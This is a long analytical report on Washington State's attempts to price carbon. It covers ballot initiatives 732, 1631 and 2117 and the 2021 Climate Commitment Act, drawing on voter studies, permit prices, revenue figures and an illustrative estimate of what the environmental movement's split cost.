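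Initiative 1631 would have won 49.1 percent of the vote in Massachusetts and 50.2 percent in Vermont, which does not allow citizens' initiatives. The journal abstract leaves out Vermont, the one predicted victory, and says that no other state is liberal enough to pass either policy. A small change in the data or method could have eliminated Vermont's narrow predicted majority.

These forecasts assume that people in other states would respond to the same campaign and ballot wording the way similar people in Washington did, which may not be true. Karceski's *Efforts to tax carbon in Washington State* (2022) describes the state as unique in its heavy reliance on indirect taxes and its low level of local fossil fuel interests. Voters might have responded differently to a carbon tax in a state that could return the money through the income tax.

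### The 20-point campaign effect

Polls had long suggested that most Americans liked the idea of taxing carbon. To find out why Washington's voters did not, Anderson and colleagues ran their national survey on November 5 and 6, 2018, the day before the election and election day. They recruited 4,125 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, and showed them all wording based on Initiative 1631's ballot text. People in Washington said how they expected to vote, and people elsewhere said how they would vote if their state held a similar ballot.

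Nationally, 77 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed said Yes. These workers are younger and more liberal than most voters, and weighting the answers to match the electorate lowered support to 67 percent. People in Washington were about 20 points less supportive than people of similar ideology and background elsewhere.

Washingtonians might have cared less about the environment than their other opinions suggested. To check, the researchers compared each person's view of the carbon fee with their answers to 11 other energy and environmental questions, such as whether the country should rejoin the Kyoto climate treaty process. Someone who supported Kyoto but opposed the carbon fee scored −1, and someone who took the same side on both scored 0. They then compared the average scores in Washington with those elsewhere.

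Support for the fee was 15 to 25 points lower in Washington than expected, whichever question was used. On the other 11 questions alone, Washington looked much like the rest of the country. None of the other 49 states had as large a gap on the same test.

The researchers called this gap a campaign effect, meaning the change in support caused by a real campaign, compared with support for the same measure as a hypothetical. They suggested that support fell partly because opponents had told voters the "fee" was a tax, and that people may also be more cautious when a vote will change the law. Money may have mattered too. The researchers cited evidence from California that initiatives starting with 51 percent support end with about 40 percent when opponents spend twice as much as supporters. The survey cannot show how much each factor contributed.

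It also cannot prove that the campaign caused the whole gap, because the researchers did not survey the same people before the campaign began. None of the 11 comparison questions was about a new tax on energy. If Washingtonians already disliked new taxes more than other Americans of similar ideology, the result would look much the same.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error was five points, so the true gap could plausibly have been from 10 to 30 points. The survey overestimated support even in Washington, where people had seen the campaign. The researchers concluded that respondents were more supportive of a carbon price than voters of the same party and background.

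In the early October poll that showed the fee ahead, 58 percent of people who had made up their minds supported it, about 15 points more than its share of the final vote. Some of that difference may be chance, since the pollsters questioned only 400 people.

The working paper's abstract listed the campaign effect first among its findings, but the journal abstract does not mention it. That is a reason to rely on the estimate less than on the precinct results, though it does not prove that the researchers abandoned it. The estimate also applies only to Initiative 1631. The researchers ran no such survey in 2016, so they could not estimate how much support Initiative 732 lost during its campaign, or how much of any loss was due to critics on the left.

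### Advertising and dislike of taxes

Supporters of Initiative 1631 blamed oil money for their defeat. Karceski and colleagues examined part of that claim in *Did TV ads funded by fossil fuel industry defeat the Washington carbon tax?* (2019). The effect of advertising is hard to isolate because campaigns buy airtime where they expect it to work. If places with more advertising vote No more often, the ads may have persuaded voters, or the campaign may have picked places already leaning its way. Television stations also broadcast across large regions, so there are few places without ads to use as a comparison.

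In 2016, supporters of Initiative 732 spent $3.2 million and opponents $1.4 million, according to Ballotpedia figures in the working paper (which suggests that Sightline had swapped the two sides). The measure still did worse than the fee. Advertising may have defeated the fee, which started from a stronger position, but the 2016 result shows that a carbon measure could lose in Washington even when its supporters outspent its opponents.

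The newspaper columnist Westneat, in *Voters keep proving it ain't easy out here being green*, thought that Washington's aversion to taxes, strong for such a liberal state, mattered more than oil money. Its voters had approved only two statewide tax increases in 20 years. *Why did I-1631 fail?*, from the UW School of Marine and Environmental Affairs, reported a similar explanation from Karceski and two colleagues at the university, Nives Dolsak and Aseem Prakash, who argued that people dislike new taxes, especially when the benefits seem to go to other communities.

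Other votes fit this account. On the same ballot as Initiative 1631, voters banned new local taxes on groceries and advised lawmakers to repeal a law extending an oil-spill tax to pipelines. But they also tightened gun laws that day and had raised the minimum wage in 2016, so they were not conservative on every issue.

In The Hill, Dolsak and Prakash also pointed out that one in four people who voted for Maria Cantwell, the state's Democratic senator, did not support the fee. If they got this figure by comparing the two statewide totals, it is a minimum, because each Republican who voted for the fee would mean one more Cantwell voter who did not.

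Dislike of taxes plausibly explains both defeats, but it overlaps with the other explanations. An advertising campaign that calls a fee an "energy tax" works only if people dislike taxes, and a voter who does not trust the state to return the money will see a tax swap as a tax increase.

Investors did not treat either defeat as certain. Stand Up Economist's *Papers about I-732 and state-level carbon taxes* summarizes a 2019 working paper by Stefano Carattini and Suphi Sen, who found that stock prices of Washington companies shifted substantially after voters rejected the measures, especially for companies with high emissions. Prices would not have moved on the news if investors had been sure of the results. The 2016 evidence is harder to interpret because Trump won the presidency on the same night, which also changed the outlook for polluting companies. Carattini and Sen estimated how the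 stocks would otherwise have moved, but their result depends on how well they separated the two events.

### Endorsement cues

Few voters read a whole initiative. Many rely on endorsement cues, or who backs and opposes a measure. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, describe an earlier experiment in which students read about either a generous or a strict welfare policy. The policy's content affected students' support much less than which party they believed backed it. Liberal students favored either policy if they believed House Democrats supported it, and conservative students favored either if they believed House Republicans did.

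Van Boven and colleagues found the same tendency in climate policy. In a national panel, Democrats and Republicans preferred proposals from their own party, whether cap-and-trade or a revenue-neutral carbon tax. Disbelief in climate change could not fully explain Republican opposition, because 63 percent of Republicans in their 2016 survey believed in it. People also overestimated how closely other members of their party followed the party line, and adjusted their own views to match.

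The same three psychologists, Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman, tested this on a real vote, Initiative 732, in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship* (2018). They randomly assigned 504 prospective voters to different groups, telling some that Democratic politicians supported the initiative and Republican politicians opposed it, and telling others the reverse. Both versions were true because the initiative had supporters and opponents in each party.

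Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in both groups, but the gap was wider when the endorsements came from Democrats. A second experiment, with 1,178 people and a design registered in advance, tested the same idea. Voters who knew more about the policy were, if anything, more polarized.

The researchers assigned the endorsements at random, so the experiment is good evidence that party cues changed people's opinions. But a wider gap between the parties does not mean lower support overall, because the total stays the same if an endorsement from Democrats gains as many Democratic votes as it loses Republican ones. Voters in the experiment also saw the endorsements just before giving their opinion, whereas many real voters would never have heard of them.

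The finding helps explain why Bauman's appeal to Republicans achieved so little. A tax swap might attract conservatives if other conservatives recommend it, but few did. At least two dozen elected officials supported the initiative, but only three were Republicans, according to the summary of a talk in EPIC's *Soren Anderson, Michigan State University* (2017). Those three were well to the left of most of their party.

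The precinct study seems to conflict with this. Anderson and colleagues checked whether Initiative 732 did better where the local state legislator had endorsed it. After they controlled for ideology, party and demographics, support was a tenth of a percentage point lower in those places, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

The two results are compatible. The experiment showed people an endorsement, but most voters probably did not know what their state legislator thought about a carbon tax. The precinct study also compared endorsement with silence. Of the state's 147 legislators, 24 took a public position on the initiative, all in support, so the study could not measure the effect of a trusted legislator publicly opposing a measure.

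Neither study isolates the effect of opposition from environmental, labor and justice groups. Ehret and colleagues tested politicians identified by party, and a Democrat who ignores party leaders might still listen to the Sierra Club or a union. The precinct study could not compare precincts the groups reached with precincts they didn't, because they campaigned statewide. Members of a group might have been more likely to hear its advice, but precinct results do not show who belonged to one.

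Researchers could have measured the effect in 2016 by adapting the experiment to show some likely voters the positions of the Labor Council, the Sierra Club and Front and Centered, show others nothing, and compare how each group planned to vote. The closest substitute in the election results is the 12.5-point gain in the most liberal precincts two years later, but that gain combines any effect of the new endorsements with the appeal of a different policy.

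## The carbon-pricing law of 2021 and the failed attempt to repeal it

Washington's lawmakers nearly passed a carbon tax eight months before voters rejected Initiative 1631. Three years later they passed a cap-and-invest law, the Climate Commitment Act, despite another public split between environmental and justice groups. The law has so far charged more for carbon than either initiative would have.

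### The tax bill that fell short in 2018

The 2018 session was the first in six years without a Republican majority in the Senate, according to The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper. Ruehl and Tosado (2018), in *Summary of 2017-2018 Washington Carbon Tax Efforts*, compared the three carbon taxes proposed. Governor Inslee wanted $20 a tonne, rising each year by 3.5 percent plus inflation with no ceiling. Two senators proposed taxes starting at $15, one with a fixed sum for people on low incomes and the other spending most of its revenue on transport and carbon-cutting projects. Lawmakers merged the three into a bill with a lower starting price of $12 a tonne, rising by $1.80 a year from 2021 until it reached $30.

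The bill never got a floor vote. Inslee said supporters were "one or two votes shy" in the Senate (Le, 2018, *Washington state's carbon tax bill dies in Legislature*). The sponsor, Reuven Carlyle, a Seattle Democrat, told The Stranger that the effect on gasoline prices was a big factor. Legislative analysts had estimated the increase at 10 cents a gallon in 2020. Carlyle also said some Republicans supported the bill, so at least two Democrats must have opposed it.

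By 2021 Democrats had votes to spare. That session, the Senate first passed an environmental-justice bill by 28 to 21, nearly along party lines, with only 25 votes needed.

### How the Climate Commitment Act works

The act limits the total emissions of the state's large polluters and lowers the limit every year. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SSB 5126* (2021), factories, power plants and fuel suppliers responsible for at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year must take part, as must many importers of electricity. Fuel suppliers have to account for the emissions from the gasoline they sell, so the cap affects what drivers pay at the pump.

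Each of these companies needs a permit for every tonne. The Department of Ecology, the state's environmental regulator, auctions permits four times a year. It must shrink the supply in line with the state's emissions limits, which are 45 percent below the 1990 level by 2030, 70 percent by 2040 and 95 percent by 2050. Companies can also cover part of their emissions with offsets, credits for planting trees or otherwise removing carbon from the air.

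The auctions have a minimum price, which is $27.92 in 2026. If the price reaches a trigger point, the Department of Ecology sells extra permits from a reserve. It sold 3.6 million of them in February 2026 at $60.43 each (Washington Department of Ecology, 2026).

Oil refineries, paper mills, metal producers and aircraft factories receive free permits because they compete with companies that pay no carbon price. Unlike the exemptions in Initiative 1631, free permits still reward a factory for cutting emissions, because it can sell any permits it does not need. However, the state gives up the money it could have raised by auctioning the permits.

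Lawmakers returned to this part of the act in 2026. KNKX (2026), a public radio station, reported that a new law would slowly reduce the free permits until 2035. Climate Solutions (2026) described the same law more modestly, as a framework for reporting and planning that would help lawmakers choose a new path for these industries. Another 2026 law dealt with fuel suppliers that had split into smaller companies to stay below the 25,000-tonne threshold.

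State agencies must spend at least 35 percent of the money, with a goal of 40 percent, in ways that directly benefit vulnerable people in "overburdened" communities, where pollution does the most harm. Utilities that sell permits at auction must use the proceeds to benefit their customers.

The act also regulates local air pollution. Ecology has to monitor the air in overburdened communities, identify the largest polluters there and review the results every two years. If the air is not improving enough, Ecology and local regulators must set stricter standards and issue enforceable orders to meet them.

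### Supporters and opponents in 2021

Inslee asked for the bill and Carlyle sponsored it. InvestigateWest's *Washington climate activists disagree about how to cut carbon* reported that the state's most influential environmental groups supported it, including the Washington Environmental Council and The Nature Conservancy. BP, the largest donor against Initiative 1631, broke with its trade association to support the bill. It also helped fund Clean and Prosperous Washington, the business group that campaigned hardest for the bill.

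Front and Centered, which had worked with the environmental groups on the 2018 fee, opposed the bill. By then it had more than 60 member organizations, including Got Green and the Seattle and Tacoma chapters of the NAACP. According to Front and Centered's *Senate Considering False Promise of Cap and Trade*, the grocery and health care workers' union UFCW 21 and local branches of the climate group 350 sided with it. Republicans also opposed the bill, for different reasons. Senator Doug Ericksen, who had objected to the 2016 tax, complained that the bill gave the Department of Ecology too much power.

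Many of the bill's critics on the left preferred Washington STRONG, a bill to tax emissions at $25 a tonne starting in 2022. Its backers expected the tax to raise $16 billion over ten years, and the state could have borrowed up to $5 billion against that revenue to spend sooner. The Washington Environmental Council avoided choosing between its allies by supporting both bills.

### The argument over trading permits

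Carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever a company emits it. But a factory that burns fuel also releases soot and other pollutants that harm people nearby, so it matters a great deal to them which factory cuts back. In the earlier example, only the first factory cut its emissions, so people living beside the second would breathe air as polluted as before.

This was Front and Centered's main argument. "We cannot trade or offset the ability of our communities to breathe," it wrote. It wanted a tax or fee to raise money and a separate policy that set a direct, declining limit on what each major polluter could emit. Jill Mangaliman, the Got Green director who had campaigned against Initiative 732, also called for direct restrictions on pollution.

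The critics relied heavily on California, which had run a carbon market since 2013. The Urbanist cited a ProPublica article which found that 52 facilities there, a majority, had increased their average emissions in the first three years. The finding better supports the critics' narrower claim that a carbon market does not guarantee cleaner air in any particular neighborhood. It does not prove that the market failed to reduce California's total emissions, because some facilities can emit more while others cut back. InvestigateWest called the effect on total emissions heavily contested, but said it was clear that the market had not cut pollution in the communities next to power plants, heavy industry and oil fields.

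The Alliance's members had supported Inslee's cap-and-trade bill in 2015, so the objection to trading was partly new. Front and Centered said it had learned from Californians who had since come to Washington to describe living under cap-and-trade. It also distrusted BP's part in writing the 2021 bill and feared that conservative Democrats and Republicans would spend most of the revenue on highways.

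Supporters pointed to the air-quality rules, which went beyond anything in Initiative 1631. Front and Centered replied that reviews would fix failures only after people had breathed the pollution. The criticism is fair, but Ecology's duty to issue enforceable orders gave communities more than a promise of spending. The two sides were closer on offsets than their public positions suggest. A lobbyist for the Washington Environmental Council testified for the bill but wanted "close to zero offsets."

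The Nature Conservancy shared some of the critics' doubts. In *Cutting carbon through policy*, it worried that the bill might not significantly reduce emissions or do enough to protect overburdened communities. It registered its support anyway, partly to keep its place in the negotiations.

### Why the split did not stop the law

In 2016, critics on the left could appeal to the voters who would decide on the tax. In 2021 they had to persuade legislators, and Carlyle chaired the Senate committee that controlled both his own bill and the rival tax, Washington STRONG. More than 1,000 people signed up in support of Washington STRONG at its first hearing, but they could not force a vote on it. This time the largest environmental groups backed Carlyle's bill, and industry was divided.

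Lawmakers could also amend the bill during the session, while nobody could change Initiative 732 after its sponsors filed it. In March 2021, InvestigateWest reported that the bill reserved about 17.5 percent of its revenue for environmental work in heavily polluted communities. The House version in April had the 35 percent minimum.

Justice groups also sought to pass a second bill, the Healthy Environment for All (HEAL) Act, which requires seven state agencies to consider environmental justice in their plans, budgets and major decisions. Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5141* (2021) describes an assessment that agencies must complete before actions such as adopting significant rules or awarding grants of $12 million or more. The act also sets a goal of directing 40 percent of spending on environmental benefits to vulnerable people and overburdened communities.

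The act created a 14-member Environmental Justice Council, which also advises the state on the carbon program. Front and Centered had wanted communities of color to help oversee carbon policy since the fight over Initiative 732, so the council was a gain, but a limited one. The original bill would have given the council strong enforcement powers, according to Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *Improving environmental justice under new law*, but under the final law it can only make recommendations.

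Front and Centered called the HEAL Act its biggest victory of the session in its *2021 legislative session recap* (2021). The act did not persuade the coalition to support permit trading, but it probably made it easier for legislators close to justice groups to vote for the carbon bill. Senator Rebecca Saldaña, who sponsored the HEAL Act, also co-sponsored the Climate Commitment Act. She had criticized Initiative 732 when she was director of Puget Sound Sage.

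The need for transport money was another reason to pass the bill. Voters had recently cut car registration fees, and the pandemic had strained the budget. The bill would split its revenue between transport and climate projects. Lawmakers had tied the program's start to a new transport funding package, but Inslee vetoed that condition when he signed the law in May.

The expected price may also have helped the law pass, since legislators voting for a cap did not have to specify a price. In 2021, InvestigateWest reported that the price of Washington's permits would ultimately track California's, then about $17. The state forecast $511 million in revenue for 2023, but the auctions raised about $1.8 billion that year.

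### Initiative 2117

State officials had said the law would have a negligible effect on gasoline prices. By July 2023, gasoline in Washington averaged $4.95 a gallon, $1.43 above the national average, and the gap had widened by 81 cents in a year. The carbon price was only part of the reason, but it gave opponents a simple argument for repeal.

Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, founded the committee Let's Go Washington, which collected 466,072 signatures for Initiative 2117. The measure would have repealed the carbon market and banned the state from creating another. Heywood argued that people have to buy gasoline even when it costs more. Lawmakers declined to hold hearings, so the initiative went to voters in November 2024.

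Repeal would have cut off money the state was already spending, with the largest immediate cuts in public transit and other transport. Microsoft, Amazon, BP and a political committee of the health care union SEIU 775 joined the campaign to keep the law. By the end of May 2024, with most of the campaign still to come, supporters of repeal had raised more than $8.5 million and opponents more than $5 million.

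Polls by SurveyUSA found repeal ahead by 48 to 34 percent in July and behind by 48 to 30 in October. In the final count, 38 percent voted for it. Repeal lost in 24 of the state's 39 counties, including Spokane and Yakima in the east. Even without King County, where three-quarters of voters wanted to keep the law, it would have lost by about 57 to 43 percent.

In 2021, Front and Centered predicted that opponents would present any referendum on the program as a vote on a tax, and that "Voters will not be fooled." The ballot title did describe the measure as concerning "carbon tax credit trading," but most voters chose to keep the law.

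The 62 percent of voters who rejected repeal might not have approved a new carbon price. Washingtonians voted No on all three carbon measures, but in 2024 a No vote kept an existing carbon price in place. Measures often lose support during a campaign, as Initiative 1631 did, and this time that tendency protected the carbon price. The law's defenders could also point to existing projects, and they had the support of the state's largest oil refiner.

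### Prices, revenue and linkage in 2025 and 2026

Companies had little reason to pay a high price for permits that voters might soon abolish. The director of the state Department of Ecology at the time blamed the repeal initiative for a sharp fall in the permit price in early 2024. A month after the vote, the price rose from $29.88, the Columbia Basin Herald reported, and within a year it had more than doubled.

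| Auction | Price per tonne | Effect on a gallon of gasoline, if passed on in full |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $29.88 | 27 cents |
| September 2025 | $64.30 | 57 cents |
| March 2026 | $65.26 | 58 cents |
| June 2026 | $64.56 | 57 cents |
| September 2026 | $39.50 | 35 cents |

Before adjusting for inflation, Initiative 732 would have charged $32 a tonne in 2025, and Initiative 1631 would have charged $25. Washington had the highest gasoline prices in the country that September, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Latest carbon auction raises $446M as WA experiences highest gas prices*.

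The program has generated more than $4.5 billion, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *CCA account spending & funds reporting*. In January 2026, Spokane Public Radio's *Washington state's climate-fighting claim is hot air, officials admit* (2026) put the total at $5 billion, probably because it included money that goes to utilities. The state spent $726 million in the 2026 fiscal year. In and around the city of Pullman, the money paid for a $2.5 million waste-processing system at a dairy farm and more than $300,000 in sidewalks, according to Pullman Radio's *Millions Of Dollars In WA Climate Commitment Act Funding Spent* (2026).

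People still disagree about how to spend the carbon revenue. CleanTech Alliance's *2026 Legislative Session Weekly Report* (2026) described a proposed capital budget that relied on $839.9 million of it. Some of that money would pay for projects the state had planned to fund by borrowing, which would free other money for the operating budget. In September, Climate Solutions complained in *Follow the disappearing climate money* (2026) that governments were cutting climate funds even in the Pacific Northwest.

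The state has also overstated what the spending achieved. In November 2025, Ecology said that projects funded in the first two years would prevent more than 8.6 million tonnes of emissions. That was 28 times the real figure of about 300,000 tonnes. Most of the error came from eight rebate projects, for which the Department of Commerce had entered 7.5 million tonnes instead of 78,000, according to the department's *Commerce submits corrected greenhouse gas emissions data for state climate report* (2026). Correcting that entry alone would have left about 1.2 million tonnes, so Ecology must have lowered other estimates too. The revised figure covers only the funded projects, many of which have purposes besides cutting emissions, and excludes emissions cuts by companies under the cap.

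Permit prices fell in September 2026 after Washington, California and Quebec signed an agreement on June 25 to link their carbon markets. Jones (2026), in *Washington Cap-and-Invest sees lowest prices in years following linkage agreement*, suggested that companies now expected access to a larger pool of cheaper permits. Lower prices help drivers but leave the state with less to spend. It raised $183 million from 2.8 million permits in March and about $110 million from the same number in September.

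Jones expects linkage with the California and Quebec carbon markets to produce deeper emission cuts across the region. But Washington companies will be able to buy permits from those markets instead of cutting their own emissions, which revives the argument over local air pollution. In April, Front and Centered (2026) urged the Environmental Justice Council to examine how linkage would affect air quality and revenue, and to re-examine the treatment of trade-exposed industry.

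Washington completed its rules in September for linking its carbon market with California's and Quebec's, and Governor Gavin Newsom authorized California to proceed (Washington Governor's Office, *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). California's air regulator still has to adopt its rules, and Quebec has to update its own, before the markets can join. The three governments hope to link them by November 2027.

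## What the split cost

Initiative 732's tax would have started in July 2017, but Washington had no carbon price until its cap took effect in January 2023. The split caused that delay of five and a half years, and any resulting emissions, only if a united movement would have won enough extra votes to pass the initiative in 2016. The split also used up money, time and goodwill, regardless of its effect on the result.

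### The votes a united movement needed

The initiative received 1,265,123 Yes votes and 1,839,414 No votes, a gap of 574,291. Each voter who switches from No to Yes closes the gap by two, so the measure would have passed by one vote if 287,146 people, 16 percent of those who voted No, had voted Yes instead.

Most of the extra Yes votes needed to pass the initiative would have had to come from the left. Soren Anderson's precinct analysis, summarized by EPIC, implies that 67 percent of Democrats and Greens supported it, compared with 7 percent of Republicans and Libertarians. Those figures match the actual result only if Democrats and Greens cast about 56 percent of the votes. If Republican support had stayed at 7 percent, the initiative would have needed 83 percent support on the left, so about half of the Democrats and Greens who voted No would have had to change their minds. The estimates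 are rough because individual votes are inferred from precinct totals.

Audubon's *The Nation's First State-wide Carbon Tax Was Defeated at the Polls* quotes Gareth Green, an economist at Seattle University who supported the tax, as saying before the polls closed that with environmental groups on board "it wouldn't have been close." A poll by Stuart Elway two weeks before the election gives his claim some support. It found 40 percent in favor, 32 percent against and 28 percent undecided, so the initiative needed only a little over a third of the undecided voters. It got 41 percent, which means that nearly all of them voted No or that some early supporters changed their minds.

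*Lessons Learned from the I-732 Campaign*, a memo by Audubon Washington's director (Gatton, 2016), reports a less encouraging poll. On October 21, when Audubon and the campaign began a final push to reach voters, only 34 percent were in favor. Support usually rises when undecided voters have to choose, so the rise to 41 percent in the election isn't clear evidence that a late campaign could move opinion. If the poll left a quarter of voters undecided, the initiative could have gained seven points without persuading anyone who opposed it.

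*Washington State's Carbon Tax* (Ajemian 2016) reports post-election research for The Nature Conservancy and two business groups, which found that very few people knew about the measure and that even those who voted Yes had little idea what it was meant to do. This makes it less likely that the critics' arguments turned many people against the tax, since voters who had not heard of the initiative had probably not heard the objections either. The critics may have done more harm by staying silent, since few unions and environmental groups explained the measure to their members.

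### How far endorsements move votes

Endorsements can help voters who know little about a measure. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, examined Proposition 7, a renewable-energy measure in California. Voters who could recall who supported or opposed it voted much like those who knew basic facts about it. But neither this study nor the party-cue experiment by Ehret and colleagues shows how many people would have voted differently without endorsements. The experiment found that party cues affected the gap between the parties, but it found no effect on total support.

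A field experiment in Oregon comes closer. For *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, Rogers and Middleton (2012) worked with Defend Oregon, a political committee that took positions on 12 measures in the 2008 election. The committee mailed voter guides to about 85 percent of households with a registered voter. The experiment compared 200 randomly chosen precincts that received no guides with 500 that did.

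The guides moved the margin between Yes and No by an average of 3.5 percentage points across the 12 measures. They moved it by 2.5 to 6 points on ten of them and had no effect on the other two, which nobody seriously contested and most of the guides left out. Turnout did not change, so the guides must have persuaded people who would have voted anyway. They worked about as well for measures the committee supported as for those it opposed.

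Oregon votes by mail, as Washington does, so people can fill in their ballots with a guide beside them. Washington Conservation Voters and the Progressive Voters Guide, published by the advocacy group Fuse, both recommended a No vote, according to Bauman's *Readings about I-732 and carbon taxes*. A united movement would have changed both recommendations to Yes, which would have done more than add a guide. If removing a No helps as much as adding a Yes, each change would have had twice the effect of a new Yes recommendation.

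The table applies these results to the votes cast on Initiative 732. It also shows how many voters would have had to switch to produce the 2.7-point gain that Initiative 1631 made in 2018.

| Change | Effect on the margin | Voters switching | Share of the switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Oregon guide | 3.5 points | 54,000 | 19 percent |
| Initiative 1631's gain in 2018 | 5.4 points | 84,000 | 29 percent |
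| Most effective Oregon guide | 6 points | 93,000 | 32 percent |
| Most effective guide, doubled | 12 points | 186,000 | 65 percent |
| **Needed to pass Initiative 732** | **18.5 points** | **287,000** | **100 percent** |

Even the generous doubled figure falls 100,000 voters short, and it assumes that the groups' recommendations reached as many households as Defend Oregon's mail. A united movement would also have brought money, volunteers and probably the governor's support. In 2018 the movement had all of these and gained only 2.7 points, although it faced a much better-funded opposition. Anderson and colleagues calculated that even if it had repeated its best gain in every left-leaning precinct, the fee would have received only 47.6 percent of the vote.

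Some opponents would have stayed opposed even if the environmental movement had been united. The Seattle Times had endorsed a revenue-neutral carbon tax in 2014 but recommended a No vote on the 2016 measure. Gatton listed several problems besides the split, including a ballot text that used the word "tax" five times and a rival public transport measure in the most populous counties, which its backers promoted as better for the climate. A united campaign in 2016 would probably still have lost, but by a smaller margin.

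### Whether unity would have woken the oil industry

The 2016 initiative met unusually little opposition from the industries it would have taxed. The Western States Petroleum Association stayed neutral in 2016, then spent $30 million against the 2018 fee, according to Stand Up Economist, Bauman's own site. In October 2016, ThinkProgress called fossil fuel companies "surprisingly quiet."

That changed when the measure began to attract national attention. In the last two weeks, the No campaign received more than $1 million, including $400,000 from Kaiser Aluminum, $250,000 from American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers and $50,000 from Koch Industries. Audubon traced the surge to sympathetic coverage in national newspapers, which were interested largely because environmental groups were fighting a carbon tax. If that is right, the split helped the initiative for most of the campaign by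 making it look weak, then hurt it by attracting the coverage that drew money to the No campaign.

A measure backed by the whole environmental movement from January 2016 would have alarmed opponents much sooner. Anderson and colleagues thought the 2018 measure "galvanized the opposition." Their California evidence on campaign spending suggests that if the oil industry had reversed supporters' two-to-one spending advantage in 2016, it could have cancelled everything the movement gained from unity.

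Refiners might not have fought as hard as they did in 2018, since the tax swap gave them less reason to. Still, Gatton warned that supporters had not yet seen "the full force" of the opposition in the 2016 campaign.

The movement could also have united behind a different measure. If Carbon Washington had accepted the December 2015 offer, voters would have decided on a carbon fee that funded clean energy, with its sponsors and most of its likely critics on the same side. That fee polled better than the tax swap, but it closely resembled Initiative 1631, which lost by 13 points, and it would have threatened the oil industry in much the same way. The case for the joint measure rests partly on timing, since the 2016 electorate was larger and the industry would have had less warning.

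### An illustrative estimate of delay and emissions

Neither version of unity was likely to win, but even a small chance of starting a carbon price in 2017 had value. Suppose united support would have raised the initiative's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The split then caused an expected delay of between six and seven months, which is 10 percent of five and a half years. The expected delay would be about three months if the increase were 5 points, and about 13 months if it were 20.

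These probabilities are judgments. The Oregon experiment and the 2018 vote are reasons to keep them low, but not at zero, because many voters were still undecided in October 2016.

A similar calculation gives the cost in emissions:

- **Covered emissions.** The state expected about $2 billion a year from a tax of $25 a tonne, which implies about 80 million tonnes of taxed emissions a year. Over five and a half years, that comes to 440 million tonnes.
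- **Effect of the price.** The 2015 review of research on British Columbia's tax found that it had cut emissions by 5 to 15 percent. The province's price of C$30 was worth about US$23 in 2016, close to Washington's $25, and the province also gets most of its electricity from dams.
- **Slow start.** People do not replace their cars and furnaces as soon as fuel becomes more expensive, and the tax would have been only $15 in its first year. If the effect had grown steadily from zero, the average over the period would have been half the full effect.
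- **Chance of passing.** The last step multiplies the result by the extra chance that unity might have given the initiative.

| Millions of tonnes, unless marked | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered emissions, July 2017 to December 2022 | 440 | 440 | 440 |
| Full effect of the price | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Cut in emissions at full effect | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Cut after allowing for a slow start | 11 | 22 | 33 |
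| Added chance of passing | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| **Expected emissions cost of the split** | **0.6** | **2.2** | **6.6** |

The middle figure equals about ten days of the emissions the tax would have covered, and the high figure about a month. Anderson and colleagues cite estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 did between $11 and $105 of damage. At those values, 2.2 million tonnes would cost the world between $24 million and $231 million.

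All of these results are illustrative and depend most on the assumed chance of passing. If a united movement would have won easily, as Green believes, that chance is near 100 percent and the middle estimate rises to 22 million tonnes. The chance is near zero if the oil industry would have crushed a serious threat.

The calculation stops at the end of 2022 and assumes that the split affected only the 2016 vote. The split could also have delayed later efforts. Within days of the defeat, the Alliance promised to take its own carbon tax to the legislature and, if necessary, to the ballot in 2017, according to Carbon Tax Center's *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum*. Its measure did not reach voters until 2018.

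In later years, progress in the legislature depended mainly on how many Senate seats Democrats held, and the movement's quarrels could not have changed the timing much. Lingering bitterness is a poor explanation for the delay, because Carbon Washington and the Alliance were on the same side by 2018. Two defeats at the ballot may still have made cautious legislators more nervous.

### Whether failure made room for a better law

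Opponents of Initiative 732 can argue that its defeat left Washington free to adopt something better. The Climate Commitment Act sets a legal limit on emissions, which they asked for in 2016 but did not include in their own 2018 measure.

| | Initiative 732 | Climate Commitment Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2017 | January 2023 |
| Price in September 2025 | About $41 | $64.30 |
| Price in September 2026 | At least $42 | $39.50 |
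| Coverage | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, about 85 percent of the state's emissions | Greenhouse gases from companies responsible for at least 25,000 tonnes a year |
| Special treatment | Slow phase-in for farms, public transport and some others | Free permits for industries that face outside competition |
| Limit on emissions | None | Falls to 95 percent below the 1990 level by 2050 |
| Low-income households | About $279 million a year in tax credits, and a lower sales tax | At least 35 percent of spending must benefit vulnerable people in overburdened communities |

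The prices for Initiative 732 include inflation. U.S. consumer prices rose by about 28 percent between mid-2018 and mid-2025, so the tax would have reached about $41 by then, rather than $32 without inflation. The law's price was much higher than the inflation-adjusted tax in 2025 and for most of 2026, but lower in September 2024, before the repeal vote, and again after the agreement to link with California and Quebec.

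The cap is a clearer improvement. Initiative 732's carbon price might have been too low to meet even the state's older, weaker target for 2050. Under the cap, the permit price can rise as the target gets stricter, unless the state sells extra permits or companies pay for cuts elsewhere.

In the middle scenario above, a tax that passed in 2016 would have prevented 22 million tonnes of emissions before the cap began. If the law cuts emissions by 4 million tonnes a year more than the tax would have by then (5 percent of the 80 million tonnes), it would make up the difference in five and a half years, by mid-2028. The law is therefore likely to do more for the climate in the long run, if later lawmakers keep the cap tight.

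The comparison is less favorable for poor families. The state did not fund its tax credit until the 2022 tax year, four years after Initiative 732 would have paid it at the full rate. The credit would have been worth $279 million a year, so low-income workers missed about $1.1 billion. According to Bauman, Sightline called the initiative the biggest improvement in the fairness of the state's taxes in 40 years. The carbon law's spending rule would have guaranteed vulnerable people and their communities about $254 million of the $726 million the state spent in the 2026 fiscal year. That is close to the credit's annual value, but a family could have spent the credit on rent, which it cannot do with a public benefit such as cleaner buses. Retired people and others without wages, however, can use the buses and would have received no credit.

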